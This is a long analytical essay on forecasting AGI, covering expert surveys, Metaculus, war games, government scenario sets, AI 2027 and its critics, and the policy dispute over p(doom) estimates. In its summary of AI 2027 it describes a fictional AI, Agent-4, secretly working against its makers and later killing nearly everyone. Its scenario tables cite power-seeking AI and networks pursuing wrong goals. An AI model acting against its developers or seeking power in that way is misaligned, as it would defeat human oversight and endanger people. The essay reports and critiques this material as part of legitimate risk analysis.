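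One simple response is to assume that the experts overestimate every wait by the same proportion. In 2022 they thought the gold medal was eight years away, and it took three. In 2026 the panel's conditional date for AGI was 24 years away. Multiplying 24 by three eighths gives nine years, or 2035.

This correction is probably too large. It relies on one question that became well known because the result was surprising. Mathematics, like METR's tasks, is also easier to check than most work. An AGI that must succeed in every non-physical occupation arrives only when AI has mastered the last of them. If *T₁*, *T₂* and so on are the years in which AI masters each occupation, then

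$$T_{\text{AGI}}=\max(T_1,T_2,\dots)$$

An early success should change this date only if it is evidence about the slowest occupation. Suppose an expert expected AI to master mathematics in 2030 and the work of a trial lawyer in 2050, and AI then mastered mathematics five years early. If she chose 2050 because she doubted that AI could reason over many steps, she should now expect it to replace the lawyer sooner. If she chose it because AI would have to earn a client's trust or cope with an unpredictable witness, the success in mathematics gives her much less reason to change it.

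Earlier tests of forecasting give mixed evidence on whether short-range accuracy is a guide to long-range accuracy. Tetlock's nuclear specialists were almost as accurate over 25 years as over five, perhaps because the same causes were at work throughout. For those specialists, a poor short-range record would have been a good reason to distrust their long-range forecasts. But the 1964 space panel was right about the Moon landing and wrong about a lunar base, which needed continued political support.

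Repeated misses in the same direction show that the experts expected AI to progress too slowly at some kinds of work. They should move some probability towards earlier dates and widen their ranges, but the misses don't show how many years before 2050 the new date should be. The institute can get closer to an answer by comparing its panellists. If those who do best on questions about real work, and not only on benchmarks, also give earlier dates for AGI, that would be a better reason to move the group's date than any single surprise. It still wouldn't be conclusive, since the best forecasters two years ahead may not be the best over 24 years.

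### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and revise them at any time. It shows the community's combined forecast and tracks forecasters' accuracy. Its forecasters choose to take part, so they are probably more interested in AI than a typical researcher is, and perhaps expect advanced AI sooner.

The site has two main questions about AGI. The easier one, on "weakly general AI", requires a single system to pass several tests, including a version of the Turing test and a university entrance exam in mathematics. The harder one also requires the system to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. In late July 2026, the community's median date was August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one.

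| Forecast | What has to exist | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system that passes a few set tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system that passes harder tests, including a robotic one | 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI that outperforms top professionals in all non-physical work | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
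| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |

The dates in the table vary enough that a planner could find a survey to support a wide range of expectations. Definitions explain some of the differences, because passing a few set tests is easier than doing everyone's job. But HLMI includes physical work, which the institute's definition leaves out, and its date is still eight years earlier, even though AI Impacts asked its question more than a year before the institute did. The choice of respondents and the form of the question must therefore account for some of the gap.

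Metaculus's dates have moved further than the surveys'. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts based on criteria like these went from about 50 years away to about five by 2025. The trend seems to have stalled since then, because in July 2026 the forecast date of October 2032 was still about six years away. The five-year figure is rounded and refers to both questions, so a difference of one year means little. The forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027* have also revised their dates more than once. Frequent revision can be reasonable, since new evidence about AI arrives every month. But someone planning a ten-year project can't use a date that might move by ten years before the project ends, unless the plan can change with it.

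## 2018 to the present: scenarios of advanced AI

Since about 2018, researchers have used scenarios to think about who would own AGI, how rival governments would react, and whether anyone would have tested it properly. Knowing when AGI would arrive wouldn't answer these questions. Some researchers act the scenarios out in games or build them from experts' ratings, and governments write small sets for their own planners. The most widely discussed scenario, *AI 2027*, follows one path almost month by month.

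### Role play

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes a game in which people play presidents, generals, company heads and campaigners. In the first version, players chose their own roles and could attempt anything. A game had four to eight turns, each covering a year or two. Players negotiated and then chose public and secret actions, and a facilitator decided what happened, sometimes using random numbers. To keep the games realistic without making them too cautious, facilitators suggested that one action in ten should be one that the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening.

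In one game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. When the game ended, in the fictional year 2035, unemployment was 17.1%, but most people were content because they received a universal basic income. Newspaper sources reported that somebody had developed AGI and estimated the chance that it was safe at between 25% and 75%.

Role play suits this subject because the outcome depends on how several organisations react to one another, which is hard for one expert to think through. Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong on forecasting the decisions people make in conflicts. Experts and novices both predicted badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Groups that acted out the roles and negotiated did much better. But the researchers already knew how those conflicts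 had turned out and could include the relevant facts in the briefs, whereas nobody yet knows which facts will matter in a negotiation over AGI.

The game later became *Intelligence Rising*, which has fixed rules. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. In each two-year turn, a team takes up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects on a "technology tree", where early advances unlock later ones. It can keep any of this secret. The tree leads up to "radically transformative AI", a technology that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll decides whether it is safe.

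Some patterns recurred across the games. Companies sided with their own country's government, though American companies often deceived theirs. Teams stole research from one another, and teams that had neglected security sometimes lost their lead near the end. When one side was about to win, the other quite often attacked. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, but usually at least one of them cheated. In about a third of the most recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories, which slowed Western companies but did not stop them.

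No team delayed deploying the technology because of safety concerns. Facilitators offered this choice in almost every game, and many players came from backgrounds where people take such concerns seriously.

Some of the results follow from the rules. The designers arranged for companies to outrun governments unless governments acted early, so it isn't surprising that governments were usually too slow. They also made technology advance faster than they themselves expected, although they later decided that the faster pace had been more accurate. The dice matter too. Several teams often deployed their systems in the last turn and rolled separately, and one unsafe system was enough to spoil the ending. If each system had a 70% chance of being safe (the figure is invented), the chance that three of them would all be safe is

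$$0.7^3\approx 0.34$$

Under this rule, a race will look dangerous even if every team is fairly careful.

Nobody delayed, although the rules allowed it. But a player who deploys an unsafe system loses only a game, and may want to see how the game ends. Real executives would have far more to lose from a disaster and to gain from winning, so the games are weak evidence of what they would do.

The players weren't typical of the people they played. Most came from Europe or the United States, and groups heard of the game by word of mouth, often through circles concerned about AI risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that games usually ended badly after the American presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. This may reflect how such players imagine a Republican president more than what one would do. Three of the four researchers also designed the game and ran the sessions, and they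 filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43.

Running the games changed the facilitators' opinions. They became more worried about a war over AI, and more willing to accept China winning the race if an agreement protected Western countries' autonomy. They had watched people playing the Chinese government take safety seriously, but that is little evidence of how the real government would act. Tetlock found that imagining a future in detail can make people overestimate its probability, and imagining the same futures 43 times, as the facilitators did, presumably increases that risk.

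Universities, think tanks, AI companies and insurers have used the game, mainly for teaching, which it suits better than prediction. A player whose careful plan fails because someone stole her model learns to ask about security, even if the game doesn't show how likely theft really is.

### Morphological analysis by survey

Each game follows only one path. Morphological analysis covers many combinations of assumptions at once, but a small group normally has to check each pair of assumptions by hand. *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) used a survey and a computer for more of this work.

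The researchers divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, including how fast it advances, who develops it and how countries compete. Each dimension had three or four possible values, which gives about 15 million combinations. They then asked AI researchers, risk analysts and others with some knowledge of the subject to rate each value. They received 79 sets of ratings for likelihood and 42 for impact. After removing inconsistent and duplicate pairs of values, they averaged the ratings for each of the 1,120 pairs that remained. A clustering algorithm put pairs with similar scores together, forming four groups, and the researchers turned each group into a scenario.

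| Scenario | What happens | When advanced AI arrives | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Countries turn inward, and a few innovators find a new approach to AI | After 2062 | Misuse, especially cyberattacks |
| Accelerating Change | Technology companies become more powerful than states | 2042–2062 | Society can't keep up |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Many limited systems become capable by working together | 2042–2062 | The network pursues the wrong goals |
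| Emergence | An arms race ends in a sudden leap in a non-Western country | Before 2042 | AI that seeks power |

The averages can't be read as probabilities. AGI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a moderately fast, competitive transition had 0.55, so the pair scored 0.53. But the chance of both can't exceed 0.51, and it would be 0.28 if they were independent. The original ratings weren't really probabilities either, because respondents judged each value separately. They gave the arrival of advanced AI 42% for within 20 years, 66% for 20 to 40 years and 43% for more than 40 years, which adds up to 151%.

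A bigger problem is that sorting by score groups values with similar ratings, whether or not one makes the other more likely. The scenarios therefore run mostly from mild to severe. Respondents thought the United States or Europe was the most likely place for advanced AI to appear (78%), but rated the impact of this as low, so that value ended up in the milder scenarios. The only scenario with very fast progress takes place elsewhere.

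Kilian and colleagues last revised the paper in November 2023, and by 2026 this separation looked like a mistake. American companies were competing fiercely and making fast progress, mostly by improving the kind of model that already existed in 2022. "Emergence" has the competition and fast progress but puts them in the wrong country. "Accelerating Change" has powerful Western companies, but in it advanced AI arrives no earlier than 2042 and giving AI a physical body is the key to progress. The right values were all on the list, and a group that checked the combinations by hand would probably have put American companies and fast progress in the same scenario.

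### Scenarios for government planners

Civil servants need a set of scenarios small enough that they can test a policy against each one. The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers on scientific evidence, consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. It then wrote five scenarios for 2030 and published the full set in 2025. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* starts from questions that nobody could answer at the time: what the best models would be able to do, who would own them, how safe they would be, how people would use them, and what the geopolitical context would be. Each scenario combines one set of answers to these questions.

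The office wanted policies that would work in different futures. For example, a law that requires companies to test their models before release could work if a handful of companies own all the best models, but it would do much less if anyone could download a model of similar ability and remove its safeguards. A civil servant can find this weakness by considering the law in both futures, without knowing how likely either one is.

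*Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends scenario planning for existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. It suggests judging each strategy against threat models, which describe how AI could cause a catastrophe, and theories of victory, which describe how people could avoid one. Planners can reason through a few scenarios one at a time, but they need more complicated methods when there are many.

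Other institutions have made similar sets of scenarios. In 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030*, with four scenarios in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The scenarios differ mainly in pace, so signposts for them are easy to find, but they don't help a planner who wants to know who will control the technology.

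The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, combined morphological analysis with expert groups modelled on Delphi to develop its scenarios. CFG admits that it also relied on judgement and rules of thumb, and doesn't claim that its method would work everywhere. *Advanced AI Possible Futures* describes companies releasing AI agents that struggle with long-term planning and get sidetracked online. This was accurate for the first agents, but METR's results show that it soon became outdated, at least for programming.

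### The British scenarios of 2023, checked in 2026

The five British scenarios run to 2030, so it is too early for a final judgment. By autumn 2026, nearly half of the period they cover had passed, and some of their assumptions had proved more accurate than others.

| Scenario from 2023 | What it assumes | How it compares with 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Anyone can use highly capable but unpredictable open models, and misuse and accidents do serious harm | Partly right: open models improved greatly, but companies kept the most capable ones closed |
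| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Companies control capable but narrow systems, and automation causes a backlash | Right about control, wrong about narrow systems |
| AI "Wild West" | Many owners, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems, and criminals have special tools | Right about the number of owners, too low on capability |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | General systems spread quickly, and one may be too capable for anyone to test fully | The closest match |
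| AI Disappoints | Breakthroughs don't come and investors lose interest | Wrong so far |

"Knife Edge" was right about the difficulty of testing AI, which few people outside the field were discussing in 2023. It had become a practical problem by May 2026, when METR's tasks were too short to give more than a lower bound for the best model it tested.

But "Knife Edge" left out some developments that other scenarios included. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model that came close to the best American ones, which fits "Unpredictable Advanced AI" or the "Wild West". In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to carry out most of the steps in a spying campaign. The office had foreseen this kind of misuse, but Claude is a closed model, and in the scenario where the misused systems were most capable, they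 were open. A department that used that scenario to plan for cyberattacks might have paid too little attention to closed models.

Two developments fit none of the five scenarios well. One is the use of AI to speed up AI research. None of the scenarios centres on it, although OpenAI's agents were completing many of the company's shorter research tasks by October 2026. The other is the pattern of international politics. According to *Policymaking for frontier AI in 2030*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the 2023 set included the question of whether there would generally be more cooperation or more conflict. That question has no good answer when allies disagree with one another and agree with their rivals. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, France and China signed a declaration on AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign.

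In June 2026 the Government Office for Science replaced its earlier AI scenarios. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains that AI had become much more capable and widely used, investment had grown, and geopolitics had shifted dramatically. The office kept its method but used six uncertainties instead of five. The new scenarios are Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. They range from slower progress and less disruption than people expected to rapid progress with large economic effects, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026).

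The original questions have remained more useful than the five scenarios. A civil servant in 2023 would have been right to ask who would own the best models and whether anyone could test them. Preparing for each scenario separately would have helped less, because parts of four of them have occurred at the same time.

### *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain as it uses each of its AI systems to help build the next.

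| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's progress in algorithms 50% faster |
| Early 2027 | Agent-2 triples the pace, and China steals it |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a "superhuman coder", and progress is four times as fast |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 makes about a year's progress every week |
| October 2027 | A leak reveals evidence that Agent-4 is working against its makers, and a committee votes on whether to keep using it |

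The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee carries on, and the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the committee slows down and builds systems that it can check. People survive, but a small group holds enormous power.

Separate papers support the story with estimates of computing power, AI's goals, security, the date of the superhuman coder and the speed of progress after it. The last of these uses a multiplier. If AI makes research *m* times as fast, then *T* months of ordinary progress take

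$$\frac{T}{m}$$

months, so a year of progress takes three months at a multiplier of four and about a week at a multiplier of 50. This is why so much happens in late 2027. The authors also ran about 25 role-playing exercises and asked more than a hundred people for comments.

They wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and started again when they disliked the result. They told one detailed story because it forced them to notice connections they would otherwise have missed and let other people check later whether they had been right. Kokotajlo had used the same form in 2021 for *What 2026 Looks Like*, which anticipated American controls on chip exports and models that reason step by step, though it got other things wrong. The authors finished the disastrous ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome. They also invited people who disagreed to write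 rival scenarios and offered prizes for them.

The story reached people who don't usually read forecasts. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said in May 2025 that he had read it.

### How the dates moved

The authors explain that 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI to arrive when they published, but that their median dates were later. Many readers took the title as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. In an invented example, a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 48% later. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive in 2027.

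Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the group began writing, 2028 when it published, and about 2030 by the end of 2025. By then the group had built a new model, in which AI speeds up research less before programming is fully automated. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their dates still differed by two years, although they had worked on the same models.

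The authors also graded the scenario's early predictions. They compared actual progress with their numerical forecasts and found that progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They later put the figure at "more like 75%". Their forecast that AI agents would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was too high. The best models scored about 75% that August.

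The story allows 23 months from publication to the superhuman coder in March 2027. If everything took proportionately longer, the wait would be

$$\frac{23}{0.65}\approx 35\ \text{months}\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{23}{0.75}\approx 31\ \text{months}$$

which gives March 2028 or November 2027. But the later steps rely on AI speeding up its own development, and the early steps mostly don't. The gap could grow if AI helps researchers less than the authors expected, or shrink if it helps them more.

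AI 2027 was graded by the people who wrote it, so outside evidence is useful. In the scenario, Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human engineers at running experiments in January 2027. OpenAI estimated in October 2026 that its agents completed 35% of its research tasks of four to eight hours. An agent nearly as good as a top engineer would surely complete most of them, so OpenAI was probably behind the scenario three months before that date. Even so, if AI has progressed at two thirds or three quarters of the pace AI 2027 predicted, the scenario has been more accurate than most of the survey forecasts of AI, which predicted progress that was too slow.

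### The case against the timeline model

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model behind the date of the superhuman coder. The most important complaint concerned a version in which the length of task that AI can complete doubles faster and faster. If the first doubling takes *D* months and each one takes 10% less time than the one before, then *n* doublings take

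$$D\,\frac{1-0.9^n}{0.1}$$

months. However large *n* is, this never exceeds 10*D*. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, AI can complete tasks of any length within 45 months.

The starting point therefore has little effect on the forecast date. Suppose a superhuman coder has to complete tasks that take a person 20,000 hours, or about ten working years. AI that starts at one-hour tasks needs 14.3 doublings, which take 35 months, while AI that starts at one-minute tasks needs 20.2, which take about 40 months. Making the starting tasks 60 times shorter thus delays the result by less than five months, compared with nearly 27 months if the doubling time were constant. Titotal argued that a model so insensitive to what AI can do now gets its early date from the shape of the curve, and that the forecast offered little evidence for that shape.

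Lifland accepted some of titotal's corrections and revised the model, but defended the curve. He argued that later doublings might well be easier than earlier ones, because somebody who can manage a month-long project needs few new skills to manage a two-month one. He also argued that if AI eventually becomes as good as people at tasks of every length, the horizon must become infinite at some point, which can't happen with a constant doubling time. He added that he and his coauthors had never based their dates on this model alone.

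These are good reasons to expect some acceleration, but they don't show that it has started or that 10% is the right rate. At 5%, the limit would be 90 months instead of 45. Titotal was therefore right that the model gave the date less support than its detail suggested. The reply to Titotal, that the dates also rested on judgement, is honest but leaves readers with less to check.

### One path or several

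A second objection applies to the form of *AI 2027*, however good its models are. Each added step makes a story less likely but often more convincing, as the experiments on the conjunction fallacy showed. Readers may remember the theft of Agent-2 and the committee's vote but forget the caveats. The authors reply that they stated their uncertainty on the website, and in November 2025 they added a note there about the difference between their most likely year and their medians. The note corrects the record, but it is unlikely to have much effect on people who remember only the story and its title.

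The two endings of *AI 2027* share everything up to October 2027, including the fast progress, so they are not a set of scenarios in the usual sense. A government could use them to think about who should be able to stop a dangerous project, but not to test whether its policy on jobs or chip exports would make sense if progress stalled. The British scenarios can be used for that because they include a future in which AI disappoints. Wack gave Shell's managers scenarios without an oil shortage, but *AI 2027* has no equivalent for people who expect slow progress.

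A single path also has advantages. *AI 2027* contains dozens of dates and numbers, so titotal could find mistakes in it and its authors could calculate that progress was running at 65% of the predicted pace. "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" contains too few for that calculation. *AI 2027* also splits into its two endings at a decision, a vote. Sarma and colleagues complain that officials can't learn from a forecast such as a 20% chance of some event whether anything they do would change it, and they want forecasters to say what would follow from different choices. The two endings do this for one choice, though without evidence that the vote would matter as much as it does in the story.

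A planner could get most of both benefits by writing several paths in this much detail, each with dates and a different assumption about the pace of progress. This would be a lot of work, since *AI 2027* took about a year. The slower paths would also need signposts. Sarma and colleagues suggest one that would work for all of them: if AI systems come to automate more than half of AI research, planners should revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios.

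## 2023 to the present: the dispute over probabilities in AI policy

Scenarios such as *AI 2027* can show officials how AI might cause a catastrophe, but not how much they should spend on preventing one. Many people answer that question with a probability, informally called "p(doom)". In 2023 Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, put hers at 15% and considered herself an optimist. Critics think such figures are too unreliable for governments to use. Forecasters reply that governments can't avoid using them. A group at RAND recommends preparing for several futures without first agreeing on how likely each one is.

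### The case against the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using these forecasts to restrict people, for instance by banning the release of open models. They don't object to academics or companies using them. They hold that a state shouldn't limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so officials who act on a probability must be able to explain where it came from.

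A forecaster could get a probability by counting similar cases, as a car insurer does, or by deriving it from a theory. Astronomers do both for asteroids. They estimate the rate of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have counted, and they use physics to work out how large an impact would ruin the world's harvests. Extinction caused by AI has no similar cases, and nobody has a reliable theory of how AI developers and governments will behave. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, which varies enormously, as participants did in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament when they estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

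| | Lowest quarter of answers, up to | Median | Highest quarter of answers, from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Almost zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor found plenty of speculation but no quantitative models in the participants' written reasons. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting.

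Narayanan and Kapoor would choose the superforecasters if they had to trust one group, since trained generalists have often beaten specialists. But generalists have done badly at predicting the pace of AI progress. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. The superforecasters underestimated progress by the most, and were still doing so in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved. This record is a reason not to assume that the lower estimates of extinction risk are better, although forecasters who were wrong about benchmarks could still be right about extinction.

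### Can track records help?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a long track record can't reveal that a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. In their example, forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event, and forecaster G does too, except that G never gives less than 1%. They compare the two using the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they calculate that each forecaster would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before there was a 95% chance that F had the better score.

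The number is so large because they give F and G different questions, so that luck swamps the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only when the true chance is below 1%. Writing *ε* for G's minimum of 0.01, the average difference per question is about *ε*²/4, and so is the variance of the difference. The number of questions needed is then about

$$N\approx\frac{1.645^2\times\varepsilon^2/4}{(\varepsilon^2/4)^2}=\frac{1.645^2}{0.01^2/4}\approx 108{,}000$$

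where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that gives 95% confidence. Only about 1,100 of these questions would concern events with a true chance below 1%, and researchers could ask those alone. So people can detect the exaggeration of rare risks, although it takes a lot of questions.

Applying the result to AI would still be hard, because a forecaster who had done well on a thousand questions about coups, floods and bankruptcies might have no special knowledge of extinction. The lack of similar cases is therefore a much stronger objection than the arithmetic of scoring.

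Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a forecaster who is unsure of a probability has an incentive to report the average of the values she considers possible. If she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%, the middle value is 0.1% but the average is 3.4%. They treat this incentive as a possible source of inflated estimates. But the average is the right number for a government weighing costs against benefits, because a one-in-three possibility of a 10% risk is worth guarding against.

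Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of milestones, such as benchmark results or economic effects, because people can check these and learn who is good at them. But they complain that defining a milestone precisely often makes the question less interesting. For example, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined "intelligence" as performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Given that definition, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but they didn't think it meant much for policy.

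### The forecasters' replies

The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses the critics of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, which allows probabilities for unique events. This misses their argument, since Narayanan and Kapoor say they object to the quality of the P(doom) estimates and not, in principle, to giving probabilities for unique events.

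Hickman (2024), a former product manager at Metaculus, gives a better reply in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, arguing that probabilities for unique or rare events are useful in general and can help with policy. According to a summary on the forum that published the paper, probabilities let people see who consistently predicts AI progress well, and they complement scenarios. If an official says that a catastrophe is "a real possibility", nobody can tell whether she means 1% or 40%, or show later that she was wrong. But the point about track records applies to forecasts of AI progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor already accept, so it doesn't justify the figures for extinction.

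Defenders of probabilities can also use a version of Ramsey and Savage's argument that choices reveal beliefs. Suppose a policy costs *C*, a catastrophe would cost *L*, and the policy would cut the chance of the catastrophe by a fraction *r*. If the chance is *p* without the policy, the policy is worth its cost when

$$p>\frac{C}{rL}$$

A government that rejects the policy acts as if *p* is below this threshold, whether or not anyone states a number. As an invented example, suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, and a restriction on powerful models would cost $100 billion and cut the risk by a tenth. The threshold for the restriction is then 1%. For a testing institute that would cost $1 billion and cut the risk by a hundredth, the threshold is 0.1%.

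The tournament's medians, 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, are both above 0.1%, so the two groups could agree to pay for the institute. Only the experts' median is above 1%, so they would disagree about the restriction. Whether a disagreement over probabilities matters therefore depends on the policy. Officials also need to know *r*, how much a policy would reduce the risk, which surveys of p(doom) don't measure.

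Some people count everyone who might ever live among the losses from extinction, which makes *L* very large. As *L* grows without limit, the threshold falls to zero and every precaution passes, whatever it costs. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief worthwhile because the reward is infinite. They are right that a government shouldn't make decisions this way, but using a finite value for *L* avoids the problem.

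*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that even under light regulation, companies or regulators will have to quantify the risks of AI. Insurers can't postpone this, because any price they set implies a probability, even if their analysts think the estimate is poor. For example, an insurer that charges $2 million a year to cover a $1 billion loss breaks even on average if the loss has a 0.2% chance of happening each year.

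Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The probability of harm needed to justify such policies is therefore zero. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they build on this to argue for resilience, which means making society better at absorbing harm, for example through stronger computer security. But a government that adopted only policies with a threshold of zero would never buy insurance, because insurance usually costs money when nothing goes wrong.

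They also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader of the essay asked how they could be confident of this if the probabilities are so uncertain. They promise to argue for the claim later. The essay by itself shows only that a figure for p(doom) is a bad reason for adopting restrictions, not that governments should reject them.

### What RAND considers reliable

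RAND's report of April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, takes a position between the two. Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5) wrote most of the text under the direction of Sarma and colleagues, who then checked and revised it, correcting invented references and overconfident claims. They noticed no bias in one direction, though they admit that the models could share blind spots. The companies that made the models also have an interest in what governments believe about AI.

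The report still contains at least one error after checking. It quotes Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts' AI predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts', although Grace had shown ten years earlier that this finding came from a spreadsheet mistake. Scholars working without language models have repeated the claim, so the models may not have caused the error.

Sarma and colleagues rate six signals of where AI is heading.

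| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | More computing power doesn't guarantee more capability |
| Investment | High | Investors can be wrong |
| Forecast dates moving earlier | High | Definitions differ and participants may be biased |
| Scaling laws, the regular gains from more computing power and data | Medium | They may not continue |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | Nobody has a track record |
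| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Experts from different fields disagree |

They explain that "high" means consistent and independent, not accurate at predicting when AGI will arrive. Computing power and investment are inputs, so a planner can be quite confident that computing power has grown quickly without knowing what the next model will be able to do.

Investment deserves a lower rating, for reasons that Sarma and colleagues give themselves. Large technology companies were investing over $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure in 2025. The biggest AI project of the 1980s, a database of common-sense knowledge called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. But some of the companies that spend the most also make the boldest predictions, so their spending doesn't independently confirm those predictions. A company may also invest because it fears falling behind a rival, even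 if it doubts that AGI is near.

### Forecasts that change AI's development

The report argues that forecasts of AGI can change when AGI arrives. Forecasting an early date can attract money and researchers, which may bring AGI closer, or alarm governments into slowing it down. Its example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and he later revised this to every two years. Chip companies then planned around the trend. The US industry's 1994 roadmap used it as a baseline, and Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because any company that fell behind the trend would lose to its competitors.

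Gordon and Helmer had looked for a probability that would still be correct after a panel announced it. The same idea works for dates. Suppose AGI would take four years even if everyone expected it immediately, and every extra year that people expect to wait reduces investment enough to add 0.6 years (again, the figures are invented). If forecasters announce a wait of *x* years, the actual wait is

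$$g(x)=4+0.6x$$

If forecasters announce a wait of 20 years, the actual wait is 16. If they notice this and announce 16, the wait becomes 13.6 years, and further revisions bring it towards 10, the only forecast that comes true once people have heard it. This ignores the time between revisions, but it may also help explain why survey dates keep moving earlier. Each forecast may be reasonable given current investment but too late once investors respond to it.

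The comparison with Moore's law is imperfect because chip engineers had a measurable numerical target, while AI developers don't agree on what AGI is. A roadmap also can't make an impossible technology possible. Forecasts can bring forward anything that money speeds up, but they may have little effect if AGI needs an unexpected discovery. Sarma and colleagues don't measure how much AGI forecasts have changed investment, so the size of the effect is unknown.

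### Preparing without agreed probabilities

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose scenarios. They want governments to prepare for early AGI the way American defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. In their view, planners should choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and would be hard to cope with. The resulting plans should be flexible enough to serve different goals, adapt to surprises and withstand shocks.

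Officials who choose which futures count as plausible are roughly judging their probability, as the council did when it listed futures for its sea wall. If they include early AGI, they have judged it likely enough to deserve their time.

They can often stop at that rough judgement, because some measures are useful in many futures. Sarma and colleagues list technical expertise in government, independent testing of models and international forums. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes and keeping long-term options open. Two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, discussed "no-regrets" actions with experts at a meeting in January 2026 (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). The term is too strong, since even a testing institute would involve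 some regret, in the decision analyst's sense, if AI stopped improving.

Nearly everyone in the dispute could support such measures, including Narayanan and Kapoor if the measures also help with ordinary problems. But most of these measures provide information or skills. They don't settle whether a government should stop a company from releasing a model that might be dangerous. Stopping a release would be expensive if the danger turned out to be small.

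Officials need the conditional forecasts that the report asks for to make decisions like these. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained why such forecasts are hard to make. People can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody tries to prevent it. AI has no comparable baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. A conditional forecast therefore has to specify what companies would have done anyway and what the new policy adds.

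### Robust decision making applied to AI

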